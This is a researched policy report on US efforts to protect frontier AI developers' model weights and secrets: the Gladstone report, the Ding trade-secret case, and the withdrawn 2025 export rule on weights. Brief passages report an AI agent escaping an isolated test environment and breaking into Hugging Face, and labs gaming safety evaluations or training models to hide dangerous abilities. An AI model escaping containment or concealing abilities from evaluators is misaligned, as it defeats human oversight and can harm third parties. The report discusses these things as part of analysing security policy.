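# The US government and the security of AI developers: the State Department, export controls and proposed federal standards

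## What is being protected, from whom, and which agencies are involved

Private companies own the most capable AI models in the United States. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others, known as frontier developers or labs, train these models and sell access to them. Governments are also interested in the models, because a system that can repair one company's software can also find security holes in another's. The companies still mostly decide for themselves how well to guard them. Several labs have published frameworks in which they promise tighter security as their models grow more capable, but Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, that these promises are not legally binding.

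The federal government has taken several approaches to AI security since 2022. It has paid for a study, written and withdrawn an export rule, warned about Chinese copying, used export law against a single company and set up voluntary testing. Members of Congress have also drafted bills. These efforts address different dangers, and the agencies behind them have very different powers.

### What a thief could take

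The main asset to protect is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Training can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The standard study of how to protect weights is a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It lists 38 distinct ways of attacking them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

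Stolen weights are nearly impossible to recover, because the thief can make more copies and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The theft leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it. The developer can't disable a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password, because the copy runs on the thief's machines and doesn't need to contact the developer. The safeguards the developer runs on its own servers, such as monitoring for suspicious requests and closing accounts, don't apply to the copy either. The thief can also train the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A court can punish a thief within its reach, but it can't recover the weights. Labs now replace their best models every few months, so a stolen model soon loses its commercial advantage, though it remains just as able to do harm.

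Training methods are the next thing worth stealing after model weights. In a later report, RAND calls them algorithmic insights and finds them harder to protect than weights because they are so scattered. A developer knows which files hold its weights, but the knowledge of how to train a good model is spread across code, documents, chat threads and the memories of employees, who can take another job. RAND counts 44 ways of attacking such insights, but it doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because much of what its lower levels of protection require is ordinary good practice that most frontier developers may already follow.

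A lab's research plans are also valuable, because a rival can learn from them which experiments are worth running. The designs of the chips and data centers the lab uses to train its models are valuable too.

### Four threats

A firewall does little to stop an insider from copying the weights, because an employee already has a badge, a password and a plausible reason to look at the files. The lab has to limit how many people can access the weights, vet those people, and set alarms on large transfers.

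An outside intruder can copy them too, and here a great deal depends on who the intruder is. The attackers in the 2024 RAND study run from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted a standard for the hardest case, a top-priority operation by an institution whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. (SL5 is the top step of RAND's five-step scale of defenses.)

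In distillation, a rival opens ordinary accounts, puts a very large number of questions to a model, and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can copy some of the model's abilities this way without obtaining its weights, so securing the weights does not prevent distillation. Three federal agencies warned in September 2026 that China was using distillation on a large scale, with tactics they described as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

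A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the user has stolen nothing, and the developer can read the logs, close the account and try to fix the weakness. Any harm comes from what the model then helps the user do, such as break into a bank.

Lab security means keeping outsiders and insiders from stealing or tampering with a developer's models and research. Model safety means limiting what a model does or helps its users do, so jailbreaks are a safety problem. A lab can be good at one and bad at the other. It might protect its weights well but serve a model that users can easily persuade to write malware, or it might train a model that reliably refuses such requests but keep the weights on a poorly guarded server. Stealing the weights undoes most of the safety work, while a jailbreak does not expose the weights.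 Distillation is harder to classify. Officials describe it as theft, but the tools against it (checks on who opens accounts, limits on use) are much the same as those a lab uses against misuse. Several government measures mix security and safety, so it is useful to ask whether better security would have helped with the problem each one addresses.

### Breaches on the public record

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved technology for training large models, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, began uploading confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, a Justice Department release reprinted by EIN Presswire, gives the total as more than 1,000 files, while prosecutors at trial spoke of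 more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

Meanwhile he was discussing a job as chief technology officer at one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about either. They also said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google identification card to make it look like he was at the office.

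A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage carries a maximum of 15 years a count, compared with ten for trade-secret theft, and required prosecutors to prove that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage, finding that the trial had shown no government ties among the people Ding worked with in China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him on the trade-secret counts to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer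 sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Both sides are appealing. The government wants the espionage convictions restored, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A sentence of less than a year for a year of copying is not encouraging for labs that hope the law will deter insiders.

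In the other well-known case, an outside hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. This happened early in 2023, and the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, recounts that executives told the staff and the board that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when the *New York Times* published the story. OpenAI also did not tell the FBI. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, this was because the hacker had taken no data belonging to users or partners. That is a sensible test for a privacy breach but a strange one for espionage, where the company's own secrets are the target.

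As of early December 2026, no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to be public, but it is unclear how reassuring this is. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that American labs' work was "being stolen on a routine basis," but he named no case. He also described a lab security official who had concluded that China was not stealing the lab's work because no Chinese model of similar quality had appeared in public rankings. Harris's firm found this reasoning baffling, and rightly so, since a spy agency that had the weights would have every reason to keep quiet about them.

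In July 2026, during a security test, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from what the company had called "a highly isolated environment," reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. The incident was not a theft of weights, but it bears on the threat from outside intruders, because a model that can break into a company by itself can also do so for a person who asks. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, said his firm's agents already got similar results without the latest models.

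### The vocabulary of export control

Much of the government's power over AI companies comes from export law. An export control is a legal requirement to get a license before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Each license covers particular items going to particular recipients. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the destination, the recipient, the use, and whether the item appears on a control list, which describes items by their technical features. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

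BIS also blacklists foreign organizations, so that American firms need a license to supply them. CyberScoop reported that for some, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial," meaning it rejects them unless the applicant can justify approval.

If a company in San Francisco lets a Chinese engineer on a work visa read controlled technical files, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export, even if the files never leave the country. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents. Ding had been one since 2021, so the rule would not have restricted his access to files at Google, even if they were controlled.

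Export controls were also designed to regulate companies that want to send something abroad or share it with a foreigner, not to stop thieves, who do not apply for licenses. BIS can attach conditions when it grants a license.

### Who can give orders and who can only advise

BIS has the most direct power over developers. It can require a license for an export and penalize a company that exports without one. It can also notify a single company, without public rulemaking, that a given export now needs a license, using what is called an is-informed letter. Two other Commerce offices, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lack these powers. NIST writes technical standards and guidance that private companies don't have to follow, and CAISI tests models with their developers' consent. A bipartisan bill from October 2026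 would have NIST write guidance on distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

The FBI investigates thefts and can compel people to hand over evidence with the backing of a court or grand jury, but it can't order a lab to improve its security.

The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, imposes security rules through contracts. A company that handles sensitive defense information for the department must meet its cybersecurity requirements, and one that handles classified information must follow additional rules. These rules apply only to developers with such contracts, and they protect the government's information, which does not necessarily include the weights of a commercial model.

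The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organizations defend their networks, can generally only advise a private lab. That advice may still be valuable, because an intelligence agency can sometimes tell which foreign service is interested in a lab when the lab's own logs don't show it. Mitch and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, suggest also giving developers more access to the government's programs for vetting staff and to its penetration testers, who attack a network to find its weak points.

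The State Department's powers point abroad. Since a reorganization in July 2025, its new Bureau of Emerging Threats has led its work on AI-related threats to national security, as Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno told the Senate in March 2026. A separate Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation handles export controls and helps vet visa applicants who might gain access to sensitive technology. Such visa denials more than doubled in 2025, mostly for Chinese nationals, according to DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. Foreign policy on cyberspace belongs to the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which moved under the department's economic growth office, as Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025) shows. (Anyone searching for these bureaus' recent statements should know that an internal cable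 told staff to write "super intelligence" in official communications, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported.)

State can also punish foreigners who profit from stolen trade secrets, under a law from early 2023. It first used this power in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). On October 19 it sanctioned members of Ding's network: Zhisuan, along with the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three affiliates. The penalties may include frozen American assets and limits on banking, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan and is trying to get the sanctions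 lifted.

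## The report the State Department commissioned on advanced AI, 2022 to 2024

The State Department took an interest in AI labs before it could sanction people who profit from stealing their secrets. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a report on the risks of advanced AI. The bureau already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and it wanted help deciding whether to add AI. Gladstone AI, which then had four people, won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*.

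Gladstone delivered its 247-page report in February 2024. The report called on the government to license the most advanced models, ban training runs above a certain size and consider jail for people who publish the weights of powerful models. OpenAI had called for licensing in 2023, as the CSIS think tank's report *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, but no US agency seems to have paid for a detailed case for licensing before Gladstone's report.

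### How Gladstone got the job and did it

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had earlier run an AI start-up, began briefing the government on AI in 2021. They told TIME that officials tended to agree the risks were serious but say another office was responsible. Late that year they found the nonproliferation bureau, which had a mandate to work across agencies on emerging technologies, and further briefings led to the call for bids. The brothers, who had persuaded the bureau to worry about AI, then won the contract to assess how serious the risks were. This was not improper, but they clearly had a view before the study began. Their co-author Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, left Gladstone to start a political fundraising group for AI safety legislation, which launched on the day the report came out.

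The work took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than 200 people. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) lists officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud companies, AI safety organizations, security experts, and both "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs. In GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said that the team also sought out people who doubted the risks, and that it spoke to executives and policy staff at the labs as well as researchers. The team then held workshops at which the government's own experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for flaws in its recommendations.

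### What lab staff told them

The report warns that someone might use an advanced model as a weapon, for example to plan a biological attack or take down a power grid, or that developers might lose control of a model. Lab security is most relevant to the first risk, since a foreign government that steals a model can use it against the country that built it. The report attributes the poor state of both security and safety to competition. It argues that a lab can expect to earn more if it trains a bigger model sooner, while spending money on security brings no immediate return.

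Many of the labs' own technical staff privately judged security at many labs "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker," according to a passage from the report quoted in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. (Exfiltration means getting data out of a network without permission.) The report concluded that attempts to take models would probably succeed without direct government help, "if they have not already."

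Other complaints were about safety. One employee thought their lab had no adequate way to contain a highly capable system, even though its leaders expected to build one soon. An expert with direct knowledge of another lab's practices said it was gaming its safety evaluations. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can adjust a model to pass them, and teaching the model to hide a dangerous ability is easier than removing it. The report therefore warned regulators not to rely heavily on such tests, which can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one.

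They also asked experts at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and called the resulting estimates informal and probably biased. The estimates ranged from 4% to 20%, according to Egan's CNN article *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*. The question is also very loose, because an election result can have such effects.

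The employees had good reason to stay anonymous, since they thought they would lose influence inside the labs if they spoke publicly. But their anonymity prevents anyone outside Gladstone from telling which labs had the weak security, or whether several of the stories are about the same lab. The report also refers to "many" staff at "many" labs without giving numbers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agreed with most of the report, criticized this lack of numbers in a long review, *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). In the passage on loss of control, he counted three worried insiders out of about 200 people interviewed, and pointed out that a skeptic could take them for the three most worried people in the sample. He wanted to know what share of those asked thought their lab was unprepared.

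The claim about weak security is still fairly believable, because the people making it knew the systems and had little to gain by criticizing their own employers. Outside specialists have reached similar views. IST, a think tank that runs a task force on defending labs against the strongest attackers, wrote in 2025 that most frontier labs remained unprepared for the most capable states. The suggestion that thieves may already have succeeded has much less support. Mowshowitz found it odd that no stolen model had turned up anywhere and doubted that every thief would keep one hidden. He guessed that nobody had made a serious attempt yet, perhaps because a spy agency with someone inside a lab would rather save that person for a more valuable model. Edouard Harris, who spoke of theft as routine, evidently disagreed.

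### The plan, step by step

The report proposed that the government act quickly with the powers it had, use the time this gained to learn more, then pass laws, and finally take the rules abroad. It called this approach defense in depth, meaning overlapping protections that still hold if one fails.

Under the report's plan, the executive branch would act in the first one to three years without waiting for Congress. It would set up an AI Observatory to track the field, form an interagency task force, impose interim safeguards on developers, and tighten controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, which mostly means chips. The authors thought that limiting the spread of high-end chips might be the most important measure. They suggested that the government explore granting export licenses only for chips with built-in technology that would reveal whether someone was using them for a large training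 run.

The President's legal authority to order any of this for domestic developers was less clear. According to Mowshowitz, the report named four statutes that might provide it, including the Defense Production Act, which allows a president to direct private industry for national defense, but acknowledged that they might not apply. If none did, the government was to ask the labs to comply voluntarily. Mowshowitz did not think the labs or the cloud companies would agree.

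Meanwhile the government would train officials, work out which signs should count as warnings, and write contingency plans for AI emergencies. It would also pay for research on safety and security and develop standards for both.

Congress would later pass laws meant to last beyond the fourth year. These would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to make rules and to license the development and deployment of advanced models. They would also set out civil and criminal liability for harm caused by AI systems. The last step would be to write the safeguards into international law, with an International AI Agency to check that countries obeyed them and an agreement among allies to control the supply chain.

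Protecting models from theft is only a small part of the plan. It would be one condition of a license, alongside rules on how a developer trains, monitors and releases a model. The plan would also ban some training, which would not be necessary if theft were the only concern.

### Thresholds, penalties and breakout time

The proposed agency would sort models by the amount of computing used to train them, counted in arithmetic operations. Mowshowitz sets out the example tiers from the full report:

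| Tier | Operations used in training | Treatment in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 10²³ | Largely free of restrictions |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Developer checks the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test; 70% moves it to tier 3 |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Developer needs approval and must protect the weights |
| 4 | More than 10²⁵ | Too risky to develop for now |

Each tier starts at ten times as much computing as the one below it. The research group Epoch estimated that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so the example's ban at 10²⁵ would have covered a model that was already a year old and on sale to the public. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, but as the point at which regulators start to pay attention. A reader of Mowshowitz's review calculated that Meta could train a single model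 with about 10²⁷ operations by running half of its planned chips for a year.

Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations." He wrote that the field moved too fast for fixed figures, and that the authors only wanted to show how a regulator could work out a consistent set. The same point appears in several notes in the full report, and TIME had also described the limit as an example. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that readers would treat any such number as a proposal anyway, so the authors should have picked ones they would really use. He is right, because an example that outlaws GPT-4 is bound to be what people remember.

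The proposed penalties are less exact. *Defense in Depth* calls for criminal and civil liability in general terms, and its summary gives no prison terms or fines. TIME reported that it called on officials to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible punishment. According to Mowshowitz, some breaches would be felonies, including continuing after an order to stop and breaking the conditions of a license. He found the wording of the second too vague for a serious crime. Developers would also have a legal duty to keep their weights secure. In an emergency, the government could suspend a license, make a company halt particular work or impose a general moratorium, and companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified.

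The report analyzes limits like these in terms of "breakout" time, a term from nuclear arms control for how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. For AI, the report defines it as the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current best. Its worked example aims for a breakout time of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions, so that even if a rival gets lucky, the government has time to notice and respond.

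The breakout time is roughly the number of operations needed divided by the number the rival's chips can do each second. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a rival would need chips that do about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second to match it in that time, or roughly a thousand of the Nvidia H100 chips that labs were buying in 2024. Keeping every rival below the size of such a small cluster would have required very tight control of the chip trade. Better algorithms make this even harder because they reduce the number of operations needed.

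The definition also assumes that the rival trains the model from scratch. If the rival steals the weights instead, the breakout time is however long it takes to copy the files. The scheme therefore depends on lab security, which the report had just found to be poor.

### The State Department keeps its distance

The first page of *Defense in Depth* has a disclaimer that its contents do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN in March 2024, while confirming that the department had commissioned the work. The White House did not take up the recommendations. A spokesperson pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation.

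In June the Harris brothers described the labs' security in more detail to The Washington Times. Jeremie Harris said that employees worked on AI on their laptops at a nearby Starbucks. The brothers had heard of people running experiments with models on laptops without proper supervision, and they called some of the security assessments they had seen "totally untethered to reality." Edouard Harris said security was "far lower" at labs without a company the size of Google or Microsoft behind them. The brothers would not say which labs they meant, and a laptop in a café is only dangerous if it holds something valuable or can reach it.

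Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it took security seriously. The year before, it had told members of Congress that it was rethinking how it published its research because of how China might use it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply. The State Department said Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult. It noted that people in the field disagreed about how serious and urgent the risks were, but did not say whether it thought the labs were secure.

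The department and the labs cooperated little. The department paid a contractor, Gladstone, which talked to people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta and then delivered a report. Some of those people were executives speaking for their companies, and others were employees sharing their worries in private. The contract gave Gladstone no power to make a lab answer questions, open its systems to inspection or fix a weakness. The published accounts do not describe State Department officials telling labs which foreign intelligence services were targeting them, or helping to keep those services out, although Gladstone thought the labs could not do this without government help.

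### Objections and replies

Some outsiders were sympathetic. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that he saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats (*Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, 2024). In its headline, TheStreet credited the authors with a good plan.

Greg Allen, who runs an AI center at CSIS, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training runs above a set size. At the time, the government demanded more information from developers above a threshold but did not stop them. Mowshowitz replied that two years earlier, before ChatGPT changed people's minds, Allen would probably have called even a reporting threshold unlikely. That is a fair point about political forecasts, but it doesn't show that a ban would be wise.

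Allen also doubted that a ban on publishing weights would work, because American law wouldn't bind developers abroad. "Would that just mean that the open source community would move to Europe?" he asked. Edouard Harris said that the authors had looked hard for an alternative but found none. They were swayed by the fact that published weights, like stolen ones, can't be recalled and can be cheaply stripped of their safeguards. Harris explains why publishing a dangerous model is bad, but he doesn't explain how a law in one country would stop a developer in another from doing it.

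The ban might also have failed in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. But they class both restrictions on open release and the classification of AI research as prior restraint, meaning a government limit on publication in advance, which American courts rarely allow. This matters because *Defense in Depth* suggested that the new agency look into blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient. The plan needed something like this, since each such advance lets people do more with fewer chips, but the report conceded that it might hurt American companies and prove unworkable.

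On competition with China, Gladstone AI, which wrote the report, replied that most AI companies would never come near the thresholds. It also argued that security rules would help the United States, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. The second argument is its strongest reply, but it supports only the security part of the plan, not the limits on training. Mowshowitz thought the example thresholds would seriously damage American competitiveness and drive developers abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He would have required labs to protect the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and would have banned nothing below 10²⁷. He also faulted the report for skipping what he considered the best arguments against regulation, that governments tend to do it badly and that big companies learn to bend the rules in their favor, though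 he thought the plan survived both.

### What became of the proposals

The nonproliferation bureau had wanted to know whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. TIME asked the department what it had decided and got no answer. The 2025 reorganization largely made the question moot by assigning AI threats to the new Bureau of Emerging Threats.

Congress has not created the licensing agency, and no federal law caps the size of a training run. By the time of the CSIS report, the federal government was worried about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. However, after Anthropic's model Mythos showed how much damage an AI hacker could do, the White House set up a review of frontier models that resembles licensing. The review is officially voluntary, but ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes an observer who calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval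 regime." Bills now in Congress would license outside assessors of the labs but would not license the models.

The government took the opposite approach to open weights. In 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, recommended collecting evidence first and restricting publication only if the risks passed certain thresholds. It added that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. The 2026 review excludes open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and a group of smaller companies campaigned for them, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. American start-ups now widely use capable Chinese open models, so Allen was right that an American ban would have had limited reach, though he was thinking of Europe rather than China.

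The proposals for increasing the government's knowledge fared better, perhaps because they required nothing of the labs. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats, which IAPS, a policy institute, welcomed as part of a "nervous system" for the government. CAISI's voluntary tests do some of what the report proposed for an AI Observatory. Security standards have come more slowly. IFP, another think tank, has since urged defense and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that such guidelines did not yet exist. The proposed International AI Agency has not been created. Mowshowitz pointed out in 2024 that the plan did not explain why China would join, or what to do if it refused.

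Edouard Harris remembers strong resistance, behind the scenes, to including the words "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks) in the report. By 2025, he wrote, whole government offices had started taking AGI seriously. He thought the biggest single influence was *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, and he did not credit his own report with the change.

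Gladstone continued its work on security with a partly redacted sequel, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published in April 2025. It covers staff vetting, cybersecurity, the physical protection of data centers, and side channels, which are ways of learning what a computer is doing from its power use or the signals it gives off. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that the brothers spent a year on the study and concluded that even the best AI data centers were vulnerable to theft of their models and to cheap sabotage that could shut them down for months. They thought this was probably true even of sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project. Edouard Harris warned that companies might end up with dozens of sites that nobody could later bring up to the required standard.

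The report also called for early export controls, and in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that covered the weights of the most advanced models as well as chips. The Trump administration rescinded it within months and turned to promoting American AI abroad (CNAS, 2025).

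## The 2025 export rule on model weights and its withdrawal

Gladstone wanted the government to decide which models companies could train. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, let companies train any model but restricted where they could send the finished weights. BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. BIS had restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, but this rule would have been the first export control on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*.

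### Which weights the rule covered

BIS added model weights to the government's control list under the code 4E091. The entry covered the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, unless the developer had published them. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting the training data did not. The threshold was ten times the one in Gladstone's example ban and nearly five times Epoch's estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4. BIS set it there because weaker models were already on servers all over the world and foreign companies had their own, so controlling them would have achieved little. It called the amount of computing a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

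BIS exempted published weights because small companies and independent researchers used them, and because the best open models were then less powerful than the best closed ones. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold. A company could also fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without a license, as long as the extra training was fairly small.

Closed models weaker than the best open model were exempt too, since an enemy who can download the better model has no reason to steal the worse one. For example, if matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt even though it is above the threshold. The exemption applied no matter who had published the open model, so a Chinese company could have freed American labs to export some of their weights by releasing a strong open model.

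The entry also covered weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. A French lab that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips could have needed an American license to send the weights to a company in Brazil.

### A data center in Poland

BIS listed 19 low-risk destinations, the United States and 18 allies and partners such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. It would normally approve a license to send weights to these destinations and normally refuse one for anywhere else. (One passage in BIS's explanation applies the presumption of denial to every application, but the detailed provisions exempt the listed countries, and the law firm Wiley reads them the same way in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.) The policy on chips was looser, since most unlisted countries could import them up to a quota equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s per country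 through 2027. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost entirely cut off.

Poland belongs to NATO and the European Union, but BIS left it off the list. If an American lab had a closed model that was above the threshold and better than any open one, and wanted to store the weights in a Polish data center to serve nearby customers, the outcome would depend mainly on who ran the data center.

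If a Polish company ran the Polish data center, the lab would need a license, which BIS would probably refuse. If an American cloud company ran it, the lab could send the weights without a license, because BIS made an exception for companies based in the listed countries, even at their sites elsewhere (though not in Macau or the embargoed countries). But the lab could use the exception only if it made sure the data center had the security measures set out in a supplement to the regulations. If the lab ran the site itself, it would have to meet the same conditions.

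The site would also need chips to run the model. The cloud company could apply for a standing authorization to receive them by completing what BIS called an "intensive application process" and certifying that it would follow the security guidelines. The applicant had to name any other companies that owned or guarded the building, and BIS could ask them for written assurances. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed authorization. The cloud company had to give BIS 180 days' notice before it shipped chips to a new site. It also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, with no more than a quarter outside the listed countries and no more than 7% in any one unlisted country.

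In this way an export rule could work as a security standard. BIS has no general power to tell a company how to guard its servers, but it can stop chips and weights from going to a badly guarded site. The rule would have given cloud companies that wanted to sell abroad a commercial reason to improve their security, without a new law from Congress. BIS thought the conditions necessary because stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously."

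### Where the rule did not reach

That argument applies equally to a server in Virginia, which the rule did not cover. A lab that stored its weights in the United States was not exporting them, so it could have kept them on a poorly guarded machine without breaking the rule. If anything, the rule encouraged labs to keep their weights in the United States, because it set security conditions everywhere else.

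The rule also did little about insiders. Better security at data centers abroad would not have stopped an insider like Linwei Ding. Giving a foreign employee access to controlled weights would ordinarily be a deemed export, but BIS waived the license requirement for people who worked for companies based in the United States or the other listed countries. The waiver was probably necessary to keep the labs running, because they employ many foreign researchers.

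BIS also placed no new limits on customers who only query a model through an app or a programming interface. It wanted people around the world to benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. The rule therefore offered no protection against distillation or jailbreaks.

### Withdrawn in 2025, repealed in 2026

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and replace it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

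This announcement left the entry for weights, 4E091, on the control list, although many accounts treat it as the repeal. An agency normally changes a regulation by publishing a notice in the Federal Register. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not yet done so when the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, so the provisions stayed in the regulations. The formal repeal came eighteen months later, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS wrote there that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule and was now formalizing the rescission it had announced in May 2025. Two law firm summaries, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), list 4E091 among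 the provisions removed.

For a year and a half the control list had an entry for model weights that BIS had promised not to enforce, and it no longer has one. No data center ever had to meet the security conditions for holding weights, which BIS had postponed to January 2026. The government can still use export law against a single developer, as it did with its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

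The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Kessler promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The complaint about foreign relations was reasonable, since an ally like Poland had reason to resent being left off the list. Several prominent American technology firms had also complained that the rule hurt their business without solving the security problem, though other AI companies supported it.

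These arguments are stronger against the chip quotas than against the control on weights. The quotas would have limited what every unlisted country could buy, while the entry for weights applied only to a few closed frontier models and still let foreign customers use them remotely. The administration could have dropped the quotas and kept the entry. Morrison Foerster points out that in November 2026 it did keep other parts of the Diffusion Rule, including an exception that helps chip manufacturers.

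Critics replied that the administration had discarded the old controls before it had new ones. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a lawyers' commentary published in National Law Review in June 2025, applied this criticism to cloud computing. If a Chinese company rented American servers and trained a model above the threshold on them, the finished weights would fall under 4E091, and transferring them to the company would be an export. Under the Diffusion Rule, cloud providers had to presume that certain rentals would lead to such an export. The control on weights therefore also restricted the rental of chips, and the commentary concluded that withdrawing it had reopened a loophole.

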